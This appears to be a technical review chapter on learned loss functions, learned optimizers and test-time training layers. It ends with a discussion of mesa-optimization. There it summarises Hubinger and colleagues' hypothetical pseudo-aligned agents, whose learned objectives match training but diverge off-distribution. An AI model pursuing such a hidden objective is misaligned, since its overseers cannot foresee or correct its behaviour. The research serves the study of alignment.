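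A loss learned without extra information about the task can be worse than the ordinary one. Bechtle and colleagues learned losses for training models to predict the forces a robot arm's joints need for a given movement. On one of two arms, the loss trained only on errors in the predicted forces did worse than squared error. A loss trained with the arm's true inertia did best on both arms.

In another experiment, outer training backpropagated through a model of a robot's movements, but the finished loss worked without that model. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that the loss had learned to represent the model's gradients implicitly. Such a loss contains information about the robot as well as the goal, so its gradients could be wrong for a robot that moves differently.

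### Losses that favour quick gains

Bechtle and colleagues could have scored the learner after many steps, but found that updating the loss after every single step worked better. The outer loss then rewards immediate improvement, even if it slows later learning. A small example shows how large this effect can be. Let a learner have two weights and the loss

½w₁² + 0.005w₂²

with w₁ starting at 0 and w₂ at 10, so the initial loss is 0.5. Each gradient for w₁ contains random noise with variance 1. Outer training chooses a fixed learning rate that minimizes the average loss after a certain number of steps. The last column shows how well this rate works in a run of 1,000 steps.

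| Steps before scoring | Best learning rate | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.175 | 0.063 |

A single step at rate α adds about α²/2 to the loss through noise in w₁ and removes about 0.01α through progress in w₂, so very small steps are best. In a longer run, the harm from noise levels off while the progress in w₂ accumulates, so a much higher rate is better. Under plain gradient descent, the steepness of a learned loss controls the step size, so outer training on single steps would make the loss far too flat for long runs.

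In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained Adam's learning rate for a small network that recognizes digits, starting close to the best value. They divided each run of 10,000 steps into windows and backpropagated through each window separately. With short windows, training lowered the learning rate and the results got worse. With windows of 1,000 steps or more, training raised the rate and the results improved. Metz and colleagues compare this to earlier findings by Wu and co-authors, who named the effect short-horizon bias in 2018.

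Longer windows can instead make the gradient through the whole run enormous and nearly useless, because tiny changes can have large effects. When Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, the final weights differed drastically. They therefore average the outer loss over small random changes to the parameters, which smooths it enough to train through long runs.

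### An objective simple enough to write down

Evolution strategies can learn an objective without backpropagating through the training run. They train agents to the end with many slightly different versions of the objective, then move it towards the versions whose agents did best. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* to learn part of a reinforcement learning objective.

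They started from PPO's general form. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let the advantage A measure how much better the action is than the agent's average. The agent maximizes the average of

rA − f(r, A)

The first term raises the probability of good actions and lowers that of bad ones. The drift function f limits how far a single update goes. PPO's version removes the incentive to move r further once it is a set distance from 1. Lu and colleagues replaced f with a neural network designed to guarantee that f is never negative and that f and its slope are zero at r = 1. According to *Mirror Learning* (2022), an algorithm of this kind never makes the policy worse and converges to the best one. However, the proof assumes exact maximization and also covers f = 0, so it is not evidence that a particular learned drift is useful.

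A network trained from scratch on five simulated robots learned to limit updates at a certain ratio, much as PPO does. The main version started near PPO's drift and could have kept it by adding nothing, but it learned several differences. Because f depends only on r and A, Lu and colleagues could plot its effect for all relevant values. They then wrote a formula with the same main features, called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

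f = ReLU((r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2)) for A ≥ 0

f = ReLU(A ln r − 0.6 tanh((A ln r)/0.6)) for A < 0

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table shows the slope of the whole objective for a bad action (A = −1) when PPO's limit is set to the common value of 0.2. A negative slope lowers the action's probability and a positive one raises it.

| Ratio r | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
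| PPO | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | −1.00 | −0.97 | −0.59 | −0.20 | 0.34 | 1.07 |

When an action has done badly, PPO stops lowering its probability once it has fallen by a fifth. DPO keeps lowering the probability past that point, but pushes it back up if it falls below about 56 percent of its old value. Lu and colleagues call this rollback and interpret it as optimism about actions that did badly in the past. Rollback keeps the agent from giving up on an action too quickly after a few poor results.

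Both the network and the formula outperformed PPO, including in environments that Lu and colleagues had not used for training. This is unusually good evidence that the network is legible, because a person read it and derived a formula that works without it. That was possible because the researchers had fixed most of the objective and left the network only two quantities to combine. The learned objective concerns how to update a policy safely and contains nothing about the robots or their tasks. The transfer tests used the same physics simulator, and outer training kept PPO's network architecture and training settings, so the results are little evidence about other kinds of learner.

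The best objective can also depend on the length of training. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) extends the method by letting the learned objective depend on how much training remains. The resulting objectives change during training and generalize better to runs of other lengths, which suggests that a fixed learned objective is partly a compromise for the run length it was trained on.

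Learned update rules can be understandable and still depend on their training. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) examined recurrent networks that receive a gradient and output a change in a weight. The networks had learned familiar techniques, including momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, and clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients. In some cases, the momentum exactly matched the best hand-tuned setting. How strongly a network clipped gradients depended on the problem it had been trained on.

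### A learning rule discovered on Atari games

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) gave outer training much more freedom. Besides its policy, the agent outputs numbers with no assigned meaning, one set for each situation and another for each action in that situation. A second network, the learned rule, takes a stretch of the agent's experience, including later rewards and predictions, and sets targets for the policy and both sets of numbers. The agent then adjusts its outputs towards these targets. Outer training thus has to find both what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions. The earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced this approach. The agent also learns some ordinary predictions with fixed meanings, such as the value of each action.

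The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games and scored 13.86 on them, higher than any earlier rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Since these are the training games, the result shows that outer training succeeded but does not test transfer. Disco57 also did well on ProcGen (a set of games with randomly generated levels), the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack, which is better evidence of transfer because it had not trained on any of them. A second version, Disco103, was trained on a more varied set of 103 environments and performed better still.

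Oh and colleagues also found that the unnamed predictions often rose shortly before a reward or before a change in how varied the agent's actions were. To measure what the predictions encoded, they trained separate networks to forecast later events from the predictions, the policy or the ordinary value estimate. The predictions contained more information about large upcoming rewards and the future variety of the agent's actions than the policy or the value estimate did. The rule had also learned its own version of bootstrapping, a standard technique in hand-designed algorithms that uses later predictions to set targets for earlier ones.

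This makes parts of the rule understandable, but the rule remains much harder to understand than DPO. We know that a prediction contains information about rewards, but not how the rule combines it with everything else, and nobody has reduced the rule to a formula. The rule may not have an inner objective in the strict sense, because its targets depend on the agent's predictions and move as the agent learns, so the updates need not follow the gradient of any single function. The equilibrium networks for image reconstruction had the same problem. One can test how well agents learn with the rule, but there may be no minimum to compare with the right answer.

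Outer training backpropagated through windows of 20 agent updates, so short-horizon bias could affect the rule. The results on long training runs show that any such bias did not prevent strong performance. They do not show that training with a longer window would have produced the same rule, and testing this would take a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same discovery procedure on a smaller scale, reports that discovering Disco57 took about 34.2 billion steps of play. Discovering its own rule took 225 million steps and used agents with shorter lives, mainly to save computation.

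The evidence that DPO and the Disco rules transfer comes mostly from new tasks with a similar learner. Sorg and colleagues' novelty reward would also transfer to new tasks in this way, although a better planner would do worse with it. ML3's success with networks of different depths is more informative, but depth is only one property of a learner. A stronger test would use a learned loss with another optimizer and for ten times as long. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point out that researchers had rarely compared even the different methods of learning such algorithms. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the open question of how Disco103 performs when a teammate is also learning. The rule comes from games with fixed dynamics, whereas a teammate's behaviour changes with every update.

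### A pixel loss that learns to encode classes

In all these cases, outer training changed the loss or the update rule, but it can also change what a learner gets from a loss whose formula stays fixed. *Optimization Encoders* (van Herten, Ben Haddou and colleagues, 2026) represents an image by latent numbers z, from which a decoder network predicts the colour at any position. It finds z for a new image by taking three gradient steps on the squared pixel error. Some sequence models take similar steps while processing their input.

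The inner loss is as legible as a loss can be, but its slope with respect to z also depends on the decoder's weights θ. One step with step size α changes z by −α ∂E/∂z, so a small change in θ moves the result by

dz/dθ = −α ∂²E/∂z∂θ

Outer training can use this dependence to control what information the inner steps store in z. In one experiment, van Herten and colleagues added the error of an image classifier to the outer loss. The classifier uses features that the decoder computes from z. Class labels are available only during outer training, and the inner steps use only pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the system classified 42.6 percent of new images correctly, compared with 24.1 percent for the best earlier system of this kind. One could not infer from the formula for squared pixel error that minimizing it would help classify images.

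This reduced image quality to 27.9 decibels, from 32.0 in a version trained only for reconstruction, although the two versions also differed in other settings. The decoder's design also matters. An earlier decoder that van Herten and colleagues trained with the same two losses reached only 4.5 percent accuracy, so backpropagating through the inner steps is not enough by itself. They measured the effect of this backpropagation separately on a simpler task, reconstructing polynomials, where quality fell from 64.2 to 38.3 decibels without it.

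Training tuned a separate size for each of the first three steps. On small photographs, a fourth step slightly improved reconstruction, but further steps gradually made it worse. Van Herten and colleagues suggest that the extra steps move z away from the values the decoder saw in training. False minima cannot explain the rising error, because the inner loss in this experiment was the reconstruction error itself, measured on every pixel. Small enough steps down its slope would reduce the error until the slope reached zero, so the steps that raised it must have been too long.

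## Test-time training layers: a memory loss that can be reversed

The optimization encoders' pixel loss has a fixed formula, but outer training controls what a few steps on it achieve. The same is true of test-time training (TTT) layers, which take gradient steps while a model processes its input. Some of these layers work equally well when every step increases their inner loss, even though that loss appears to measure memory and researchers usually design the layers as memories.

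### A network that learns while it reads

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. It compares the current token's query with all the keys, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent layers instead compress the text into a state of fixed size. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced layers whose state is a small network f. Its weights W change as the model reads, so researchers call them fast weights. The rest of the model's weights stay fixed after training.

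For each token, which arrives as a vector x, the layer first computes a key, a value and a query with three learned matrices:

k = θ_K x, v = θ_V x, q = θ_Q x

It then takes a gradient step that brings f's prediction from the key closer to the value:

W ← W − η ∂/∂W ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

Finally, the layer passes the query q through the updated network and outputs f(q; W). To save time, Sun and colleagues compute the gradients for 16 tokens at once, all from the same weights.

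The outer loss is the whole model's error in predicting the next token. Training backpropagates through the inner steps and adjusts the three matrices along with the model's other parameters. The formula of the inner loss is fixed, but θ_K determines the input to f and θ_V determines the values f has to predict. Sun and colleagues describe outer training as selecting one task from a family. The outer loss doesn't require the values to be worth remembering or f to predict them well. As *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) points out about a related layer, the two loops optimize different quantities.

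Most researchers nevertheless interpret the layer as a memory that stores key-value pairs in W and retrieves them with queries. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes a formal version of this interpretation by Wang and co-authors, in which the layer first fits f by regression so that f(kᵢ) is close to vᵢ for every earlier token, and then evaluates f at the query. If this is right, a lower inner loss means a better memory, which is a reason to give the layer a deeper inner network or a stronger optimizer. Titans and LaCT, two later layers of this kind, have both.

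Researchers still design new models around the interpretation of these layers as memory. The model in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) finds a hidden passkey with over 90 percent accuracy, even in texts eight times as long as those in training. Its attention layers cover only a window of nearby tokens, so the fast weights probably store the passkey.

### Four experiments against the memory reading

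Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that the layers do not work as memories. They tested LaCT, which updates its fast weights once per large chunk of tokens, in a 760-million-parameter language model and in a model that generates new views of a scene from two photographs. They also tested ViTTT, a layer for classifying images. Both layers replace the squared error with the inner-product loss −v·f(k), which is low when f(k) is large and points in the same direction as v.

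In the first experiment, trained LaCT models ran more inner steps per update than in training. The inner loss fell, but the models got steadily worse at both language modeling and synthesizing new views.

In the second, they reversed the inner gradient, so every update raises the inner loss. In the third, they replaced the query with the key when reading from the fast weights.

| Version | Language (perplexity, lower is better) | New views (decibels, higher is better) | Image classification |
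|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key instead of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The fourth experiment compared the queries and keys inside a trained view-generation model. A two-dimensional map showed the two in different regions, so the model evaluates f at points unlike those f was fitted on. Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval therefore cannot be reliable. But the comparison lacks a baseline, because they do not show the same map for an ordinary attention layer, which also computes queries and keys with separate matrices.

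Liu and colleagues trained the ascent models from scratch with the reversed update, so all the other weights could adapt to it. The result shows that the objective's direction is not needed, but it doesn't show that a model would still work if the update were reversed after training.

In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) reversed the gradient in trained models without retraining them. On about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,595.69 in a model with 760 million parameters and from 11.34 to 1,530.27 in one with 1.3 billion. These models use TTT-Linear, one of Sun and colleagues' original layers, so the two experiments differ in layer type as well as in whether the models were retrained.

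### Why the sign does not matter

The ascent result has a simple explanation when f is a single matrix, f(k) = Wk. The gradient of the inner-product loss −v·Wk is −vkᵀ, so a descent step adds the outer product of value and key:

W ← W + ηvkᵀ

If W starts at zero, the output for a query q after t tokens is

Wq = η Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

This is linear attention, a simplified form of attention that weights each earlier value by the inner product of its key with the query. Gradient ascent subtracts the outer products instead and returns −Wq. Since v = θ_V x, changing the sign of θ_V restores Wq. Descent with θ_V and ascent with −θ_V therefore give the same output, and so the same outer loss, for every text. SATNet's clause matrix was ambiguous in the same way, because S and QS gave identical answers.

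Hu proves a version for inner networks with several layers. The proof keeps the values unchanged and flips the sign of the last inner layer's starting weights and of the matrix that reads the output. If the loss is reversed without retraining, no weights change to compensate. The reversal then flips the sign of everything the fast weights have learned from the text, so the later layers receive inputs they were not fitted to.

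The same derivation weakens the argument that the layer has no memory. Suppose the layer stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under (0, 1), with η = 1. After descent, W is (3, 5), and the query (0, 1) returns 5. After ascent, W is (−3, −5), and the same query returns −5, which a later layer can turn back into 5 by multiplying by −1. The inner loss for the key (0, 1) and its value 5 is −25 after descent and 25 after ascent, but the value can be recovered exactly in both cases. The ascent experiment therefore shows that the inner loss does not measure how well the layer stores values, but, as Hu also notes, it does not show that the layer has no memory.

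The squared-error loss ½(Wk − v)² does not have this symmetry. The table shows the prediction Wk after repeatedly storing the value v = 1 under the key k = 1, starting from W = 0 with a step size of 0.35.

| Number of writes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, descent | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 3.50 |
| Inner product, ascent | −0.35 | −0.70 | −1.05 | −3.50 |
| Squared error, descent | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
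| Squared error, ascent | −0.35 | −0.82 | −1.46 | −19.11 |

The first two rows differ only in sign. With squared error, each descent step subtracts part of the current prediction before adding the new value, so the prediction settles at 1. Ascent increases the error at every step, and changing the sign of one row does not produce the other. Hu trained a small classifier with squared error in both directions to learn eight classes from 12 labelled examples. Its accuracy was 79.47 percent with descent and 70.38 percent with ascent, so outer training could still make the reversed rule usable, but with lower accuracy.

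The gradient of a squared error includes the layer's own prediction, unlike that of an inner product, but this term may matter little in large models. When Hu removed it from the gradient in trained TTT-Linear models, perplexity rose by about 3 percent. Freezing the fast weights more than quadrupled perplexity. The models therefore depend heavily on their inner updates, but only slightly on this explicit error correction. The remaining gradient still depends on the fast weights through a normalization step, so it may correct some errors too.

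### More steps, and keys instead of queries

The harm from extra inner steps resembles what happened to energy networks trained through ten steps of descent. Outer training fitted the rest of the model to the result of a particular number of steps, so a different number gives it unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues offer the same explanation. Extra steps could also disrupt a memory if later layers relied on its contents being in a particular format. The experiment therefore shows that solver independence fails, but it is weak evidence against the view that the layer stores information.

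The effect is also not universal. *GradMem* (2026) describes a model that writes a text into memory by gradient descent. On a task of retrieving values from 96 key–value pairs, some versions became more accurate when they took more gradient steps than in training, and a lower inner loss was associated with higher accuracy. The inner loss here measures how well the model reconstructs the actual tokens, so outer training is less able to change what a low loss means.

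Replacing the query with the key does not rule out retrieval either. In the linear case, the output becomes η Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·kₜ), which still returns the values of earlier tokens whose keys resemble the current key. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, had already found that this replacement does little harm. When they used the key and read from the fast weights before the current update, the loss rose only from 2.818 to 2.819. They suggest that the model's sliding-window attention already provides enough recent context. Without any TTT layers, the loss was 2.827, so these layers contributed little and changing them could hardly have a large effect. LaCT's language model also combines sliding-window attention with TTT layers, which may be one reason it tolerates so many changes.

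### How far the equivalence with linear attention goes

Liu and colleagues extend the derivation to deeper inner networks. They require the last layer of f to be linear and to have no bias, so that f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for all the earlier layers. Let φᵢ be those layers just before the update on token i, and let

gᵢ = −η ∂L/∂f

be the step size times the direction in which the inner loss L pushes the output at kᵢ. With one gradient step per token, the output is

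(W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢφᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φₜ₊₁(qₜ)

This has the form of linear attention, with φᵢ(kᵢ) as the keys, gᵢ as the values and φₜ₊₁(qₜ) as the query. Momentum changes only the weights in the sum. The theorem does not strictly cover TTT-Linear, which has a bias. Liu and colleagues say that Titans meets the conditions, but they have not tested it.

The theorem is exact, but "linear" can mislead. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key and value do not depend on the layer's state. In the layers the theorem covers, every earlier update has changed φᵢ, and with squared error gᵢ also depends on what W already predicts. The theorem therefore applies to layers that overwrite old associations as well as layers that only add new ones, and it cannot show that a layer does not memorize. Linear attention itself has long been interpreted as memory. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that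 −v·Wk is the energy function of a Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory.

The stronger evidence for Liu and colleagues' view is experimental. They removed the original layers' features one after another until only linear attention was left. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Perplexity | New views (decibels) | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
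| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Inner steps update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| No weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63% |
| Single linear layer | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| No learned step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| No momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| Linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

Liu and colleagues report that the full reduction to linear attention worsens results by 0.87 in perplexity and 0.24 decibels relative to the best version, in the second row. Compared with the original, results worsen by only 0.37 in perplexity and 0.21 decibels, and image classification improves slightly. The best version keeps the inner network's hidden layers fixed while the model processes the text, so training them on the text did not help. Most of the increase in perplexity comes from the last change, which for LaCT removes a step that evens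 out the strength of each update in different directions.

Consistent with this, an independent study by Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), *Modular TTT*, varied the parts of TTT layers separately and found that squared error and inner product performed similarly. Deeper inner networks tended to do worse, although a single nonlinear layer helped. The best version performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet, a strong recurrent layer with a linear memory.

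The inner network matters much more when the outer weights cannot adapt. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ordinary attention layers in a trained image classifier and kept all its other weights. The second column shows accuracy after training only the new parameters, and the third shows accuracy after training everything.

| Layer | New parameters only | All parameters |
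|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3.71% | 63.30% |
| Linear attention with learned projections | 24.39% | 66.23% |
| TTT with a two-layer inner network | 65.98% | 68.14% |
| TTT with a gated inner network | 67.33% | 69.25% |

The original classifier scored 72.05 percent. Plain linear attention adds no trainable parameters, but the version with learned projections, in the second row, adds as many as the two-layer network, so it is the fairer comparison. The two-layer network's last layer is linear, so it too can be written in Liu and colleagues' form, yet it beats plain linear attention by about 62 points and the version with learned projections by about 42. When all the weights can adapt, those leads shrink to about 5 and 2 points. Liu and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, which gave outer training the best chance to make up for a simpler inner loop.

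### Solving the memory problem exactly

LaCT takes a single gradient step per chunk, so its inner problem always remains partly unsolved. The Mesa layer, which von Oswald and colleagues use in their MesaNet models, solves its inner problem to optimality at every token. It finds the matrix W that minimizes

½ Σᵢ ζᵢ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + ½ tr(WΛWᵀ)

where the weights ζᵢ let old tokens fade and the Λ term keeps W small. The solution is

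W = G(H + Λ)⁻¹, with G = Σᵢ ζᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σᵢ ζᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ

A small example shows the benefit. The layer stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0), then the value 0 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what each rule returns for the two keys, with a step size of 1, no fading and a negligible Λ.

| Rule | First key (should be 1) | Second key (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the inner product (linear attention) | 1 | 0.6 |
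| One step on the squared error (DeltaNet) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Exact least squares (Mesa) | 1 | 0 |

Linear attention mixes up the keys because it doesn't account for their overlap. DeltaNet corrects the second answer but makes the first worse, while the exact solution produces both correctly.

Part of Liu and colleagues' argument carries over. The layer's output is Gq∗, where q∗ = (H + Λ)⁻¹q, so it too has the form of linear attention with a modified query. With zero solver steps, q∗ equals q and only ordinary linear attention with fading remains. The sign of the values is still arbitrary, because flipping it only flips the sign of W. However, the direction of the objective is not arbitrary, because the squared error has no maximum and the layer could not solve a reversed problem. The experiment with extra steps does not carry over either, since any solver that reaches the minimum returns the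 same W.

In tests with up to a billion parameters, MesaNet had lower perplexity than earlier recurrent models with the same overall architecture, and it did better on tasks that require recalling or using distant text. It still recalled less than transformers. Solving the inner problem better coincided with better predictions, unlike in LaCT. But each model learned its keys and values for its own update rule, so the comparison shows that exact solving is a good design, but not that it would improve a model trained with single steps.

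### Nested learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the memory reading beyond TTT layers. It describes a model and its training as nested optimization problems, each of which compresses its own stream of information. For example, a TTT layer compresses tokens, while an optimizer such as Adam compresses gradients. The paper's model, HOPE, combines a layer that learns to change its own update rule with blocks of weights that update at different rates, so that some information lasts longer than the rest.

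Researchers disagree about whether the critique applies to nested learning. Liu and colleagues exclude it from their analysis, along with methods that train on the final task loss. Tandon and colleagues list it among the methods that learn to predict values from keys. The theorem applies to any part of a nested learning model that takes gradient steps to predict values from keys and has a linear last layer without a bias. However, nobody in this exchange has repeated the ascent or extra-step experiments on HOPE.

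The sign symmetry is also a problem for the framework, because the same linear attention layer minimizes −v·Wk with one choice of θ_V and maximizes it with the opposite choice. Describing an update as optimization therefore does not show what the update is for.

### When the inner loss is the real prediction loss

Tandon and colleagues remove the learned keys and values from the inner loss. Their model, TTT-E2E, updates some of its ordinary layers on the loss

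ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | earlier text; W)

which is the error in predicting the actual next token. The outer loss is the average of the same quantity over the text, computed as the weights change. Outer training mainly has to find starting weights from which these updates work well.

Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude such models, and their explanation of gradient ascent does not carry over because the target is a real token, not a learned value whose sign could change. A low inner loss also means that the model predicts the text well. In Tandon and colleagues' comparison, replacing the key–value loss with the prediction loss lowered the final loss from 2.819 to 2.806, and updating only the last quarter of the model's blocks brought it to 2.805. In larger models, the advantage over a transformer with full attention persisted up to 128,000 tokens.

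A meaningful objective was not enough by itself. In a small experiment without attention, Tandon and colleagues took the same inner steps from weights produced by ordinary training, and the model did only slightly better than one with no memory. When the starting weights were trained for the updates, it did almost as well as full attention. Because those weights are fitted to a particular step size and number of steps, TTT-E2E may share LaCT's sensitivity to the inner solver even though its objective is the right one.

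The prediction loss also describes the task only when the text is real. TTT-E2E keeps updating on tokens it has generated. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that keeping a single update on generated text can make a model worse at predicting the next real passage. The damage tended to be greater when the gradient from the generated text opposed the gradient from that passage. The two gradients conflicted more often after the models had repeatedly trained on their own output.

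## What the cases suggest about objectives that networks form on their own

Test-time training layers take gradient steps because a programmer designed them to. Training might also produce a network that searches for good answers without a built-in optimizer, because searching improves its score. The search would then have an objective that nobody chose, and nobody would know where in the weights to look for it.

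*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for this possibility. An optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; the optimizer was the person who designed it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the objective it uses in its search. The base objective is the score used in training, which corresponds to the outer loss of an optimization layer.

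A network's mesa-objective, the one it forms on its own, can agree with the training objective during training and differ from it elsewhere. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would score the same in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would go to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

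They expect search to be most useful when tasks are varied. In their toy model, an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. Building a search that contributes x in any situation costs f(x), and the rest goes into tuning the network for each situation separately. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

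For example, if P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x is 1 for two situations, 5 for ten and 10 for twenty. With twenty situations, building the search uses the whole budget, since f(10) = 100. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on many questionable simplifications.

### Building the optimizer in on purpose

One proposal for reducing the risk is to hard-code the optimizer and let training supply only the objective, as in an optimization layer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network may gain less from developing its own search if it already contains a strong one. They also suggest that the designer may be able to train the objective directly, for instance by fitting a model to predict the reward and giving its predictions to a hand-written search.

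One objection is that the danger comes from a wrong objective, whether the optimizer is learned or built in. A hand-written search may pursue a wrong objective more effectively than a learned search would. Defenders of the proposal answer that with a built-in optimizer, the programmer at least knows where the objective is and can inspect it, restrict its form or fit it to a target.

The optimization layers only partly support this proposal. Researchers knew where SATNet's objective was, so they could decode it and check it against the rules of Sudoku, but only after discovering that the clause matrix was the wrong thing to read. A model trained directly to predict reward has to be accurate even where a bad prediction would still lead to a good action. Most of the layers have no such requirement, because their outer loss depends only on the solver's output. Hard-coding the solver and training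 the objective through it therefore loses much of the proposal's promised benefit. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that even a directly trained objective remains underdetermined outside the training distribution.

### What training on outputs selects

Hubinger and colleagues describe the relation between the two levels with a pair of equations:

θ∗ = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

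Training chooses the parameters θ whose policy π_θ does best on the base objective. If the inner search is perfect, that policy is also the best one under the mesa-objective. The optimization layers show what can happen when the search is imperfect.

1. Training scores a system's outputs, not its inner objective.
2. The outputs depend on the objective and the solver together.
3. Some combinations score well in training even though the optimum of their objective is not the right answer.
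4. More search changes the solver, and new inputs can move the optimum, so combinations that agreed in training may then disagree.

The objective alone may therefore misdescribe what a system does now, and the system's present behaviour may not reliably predict what it would do with more search.

The earlier cases mainly support the third premise. SATNet solved fewer puzzles with the true rules than with its learned numbers, energy networks trained through ten steps had minima in the wrong places, and an agent without memory ate far more worms when its reward was mostly for novelty. But a mismatch is not inevitable. When Agrawal and colleagues gave a learner an exact solver, the right form of objective and varied budgets, it nearly recovered the true utility function. The first premise also fails for some systems, such as the reasoning models whose training penalizes settling on a wrong answer.

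Hubinger and colleagues anticipated one version of the problem, which they call suboptimality alignment. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because its world model wrongly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed, so a better world model would end the good behaviour. Similarly, the copying network whose objective has its minimum at twice the right answer copies correctly only because its search stops after one step.

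### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who does not know how well an agent plans cannot work out its objective, even from everything it does. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

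Any policy is compatible with any reward, because there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. For example, at least three explanations fit an agent that always chooses tea over coffee.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | choose the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | choose the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | choose tea whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observations would not reduce the ambiguity. That makes it worse than the ambiguity of the cost vectors on the unit square, which new constraints could narrow.

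Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy π can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can also turn π into a degenerate pair, such as a zero reward with a planner that always returns π, so in any reasonable programming language the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite either.

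Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People still often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or mistake, and that a machine would need such assumptions too.

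All the pairs of reward and planner that fit make the same predictions as long as each reward stays with its planner. Their predictions differ when someone takes out the reward and optimizes it with another planner, as in the test of solver independence. The designer of an optimization layer knows the solver, which supplies the missing assumption. However, the surrounding weights can act as part of the planner. Test-time training layers with a reversed memory loss worked about as well as the originals because the rest of the model could undo the change of sign, much like the second row of the table.

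### A planning agent away from its usual plans

Among agents that plan, the closest evidence comes from MuZero, which reached superhuman performance in Go, chess and shogi. It plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, the value of a position and the likely next action, but not what the next position looks like. MuZero uses these predictions to score candidate plans, so they act like an inner objective. The solver is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on promising ones.

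MuZero does not backpropagate through this search, so the gradient cannot tune the model to the search the way it tunes an energy trained through ten solver steps. During training, MuZero runs the model along the actions taken in a segment of a real game and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. The results of earlier searches serve as targets for the other predictions. The search also selects the actions that produce the training data, so it still influences where the model becomes accurate.

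In the search, a policy network supplies a prior probability π for each action. At every point, the search simulates the action with the highest value of

Q + cπ√(ΣN)/(1 + N)

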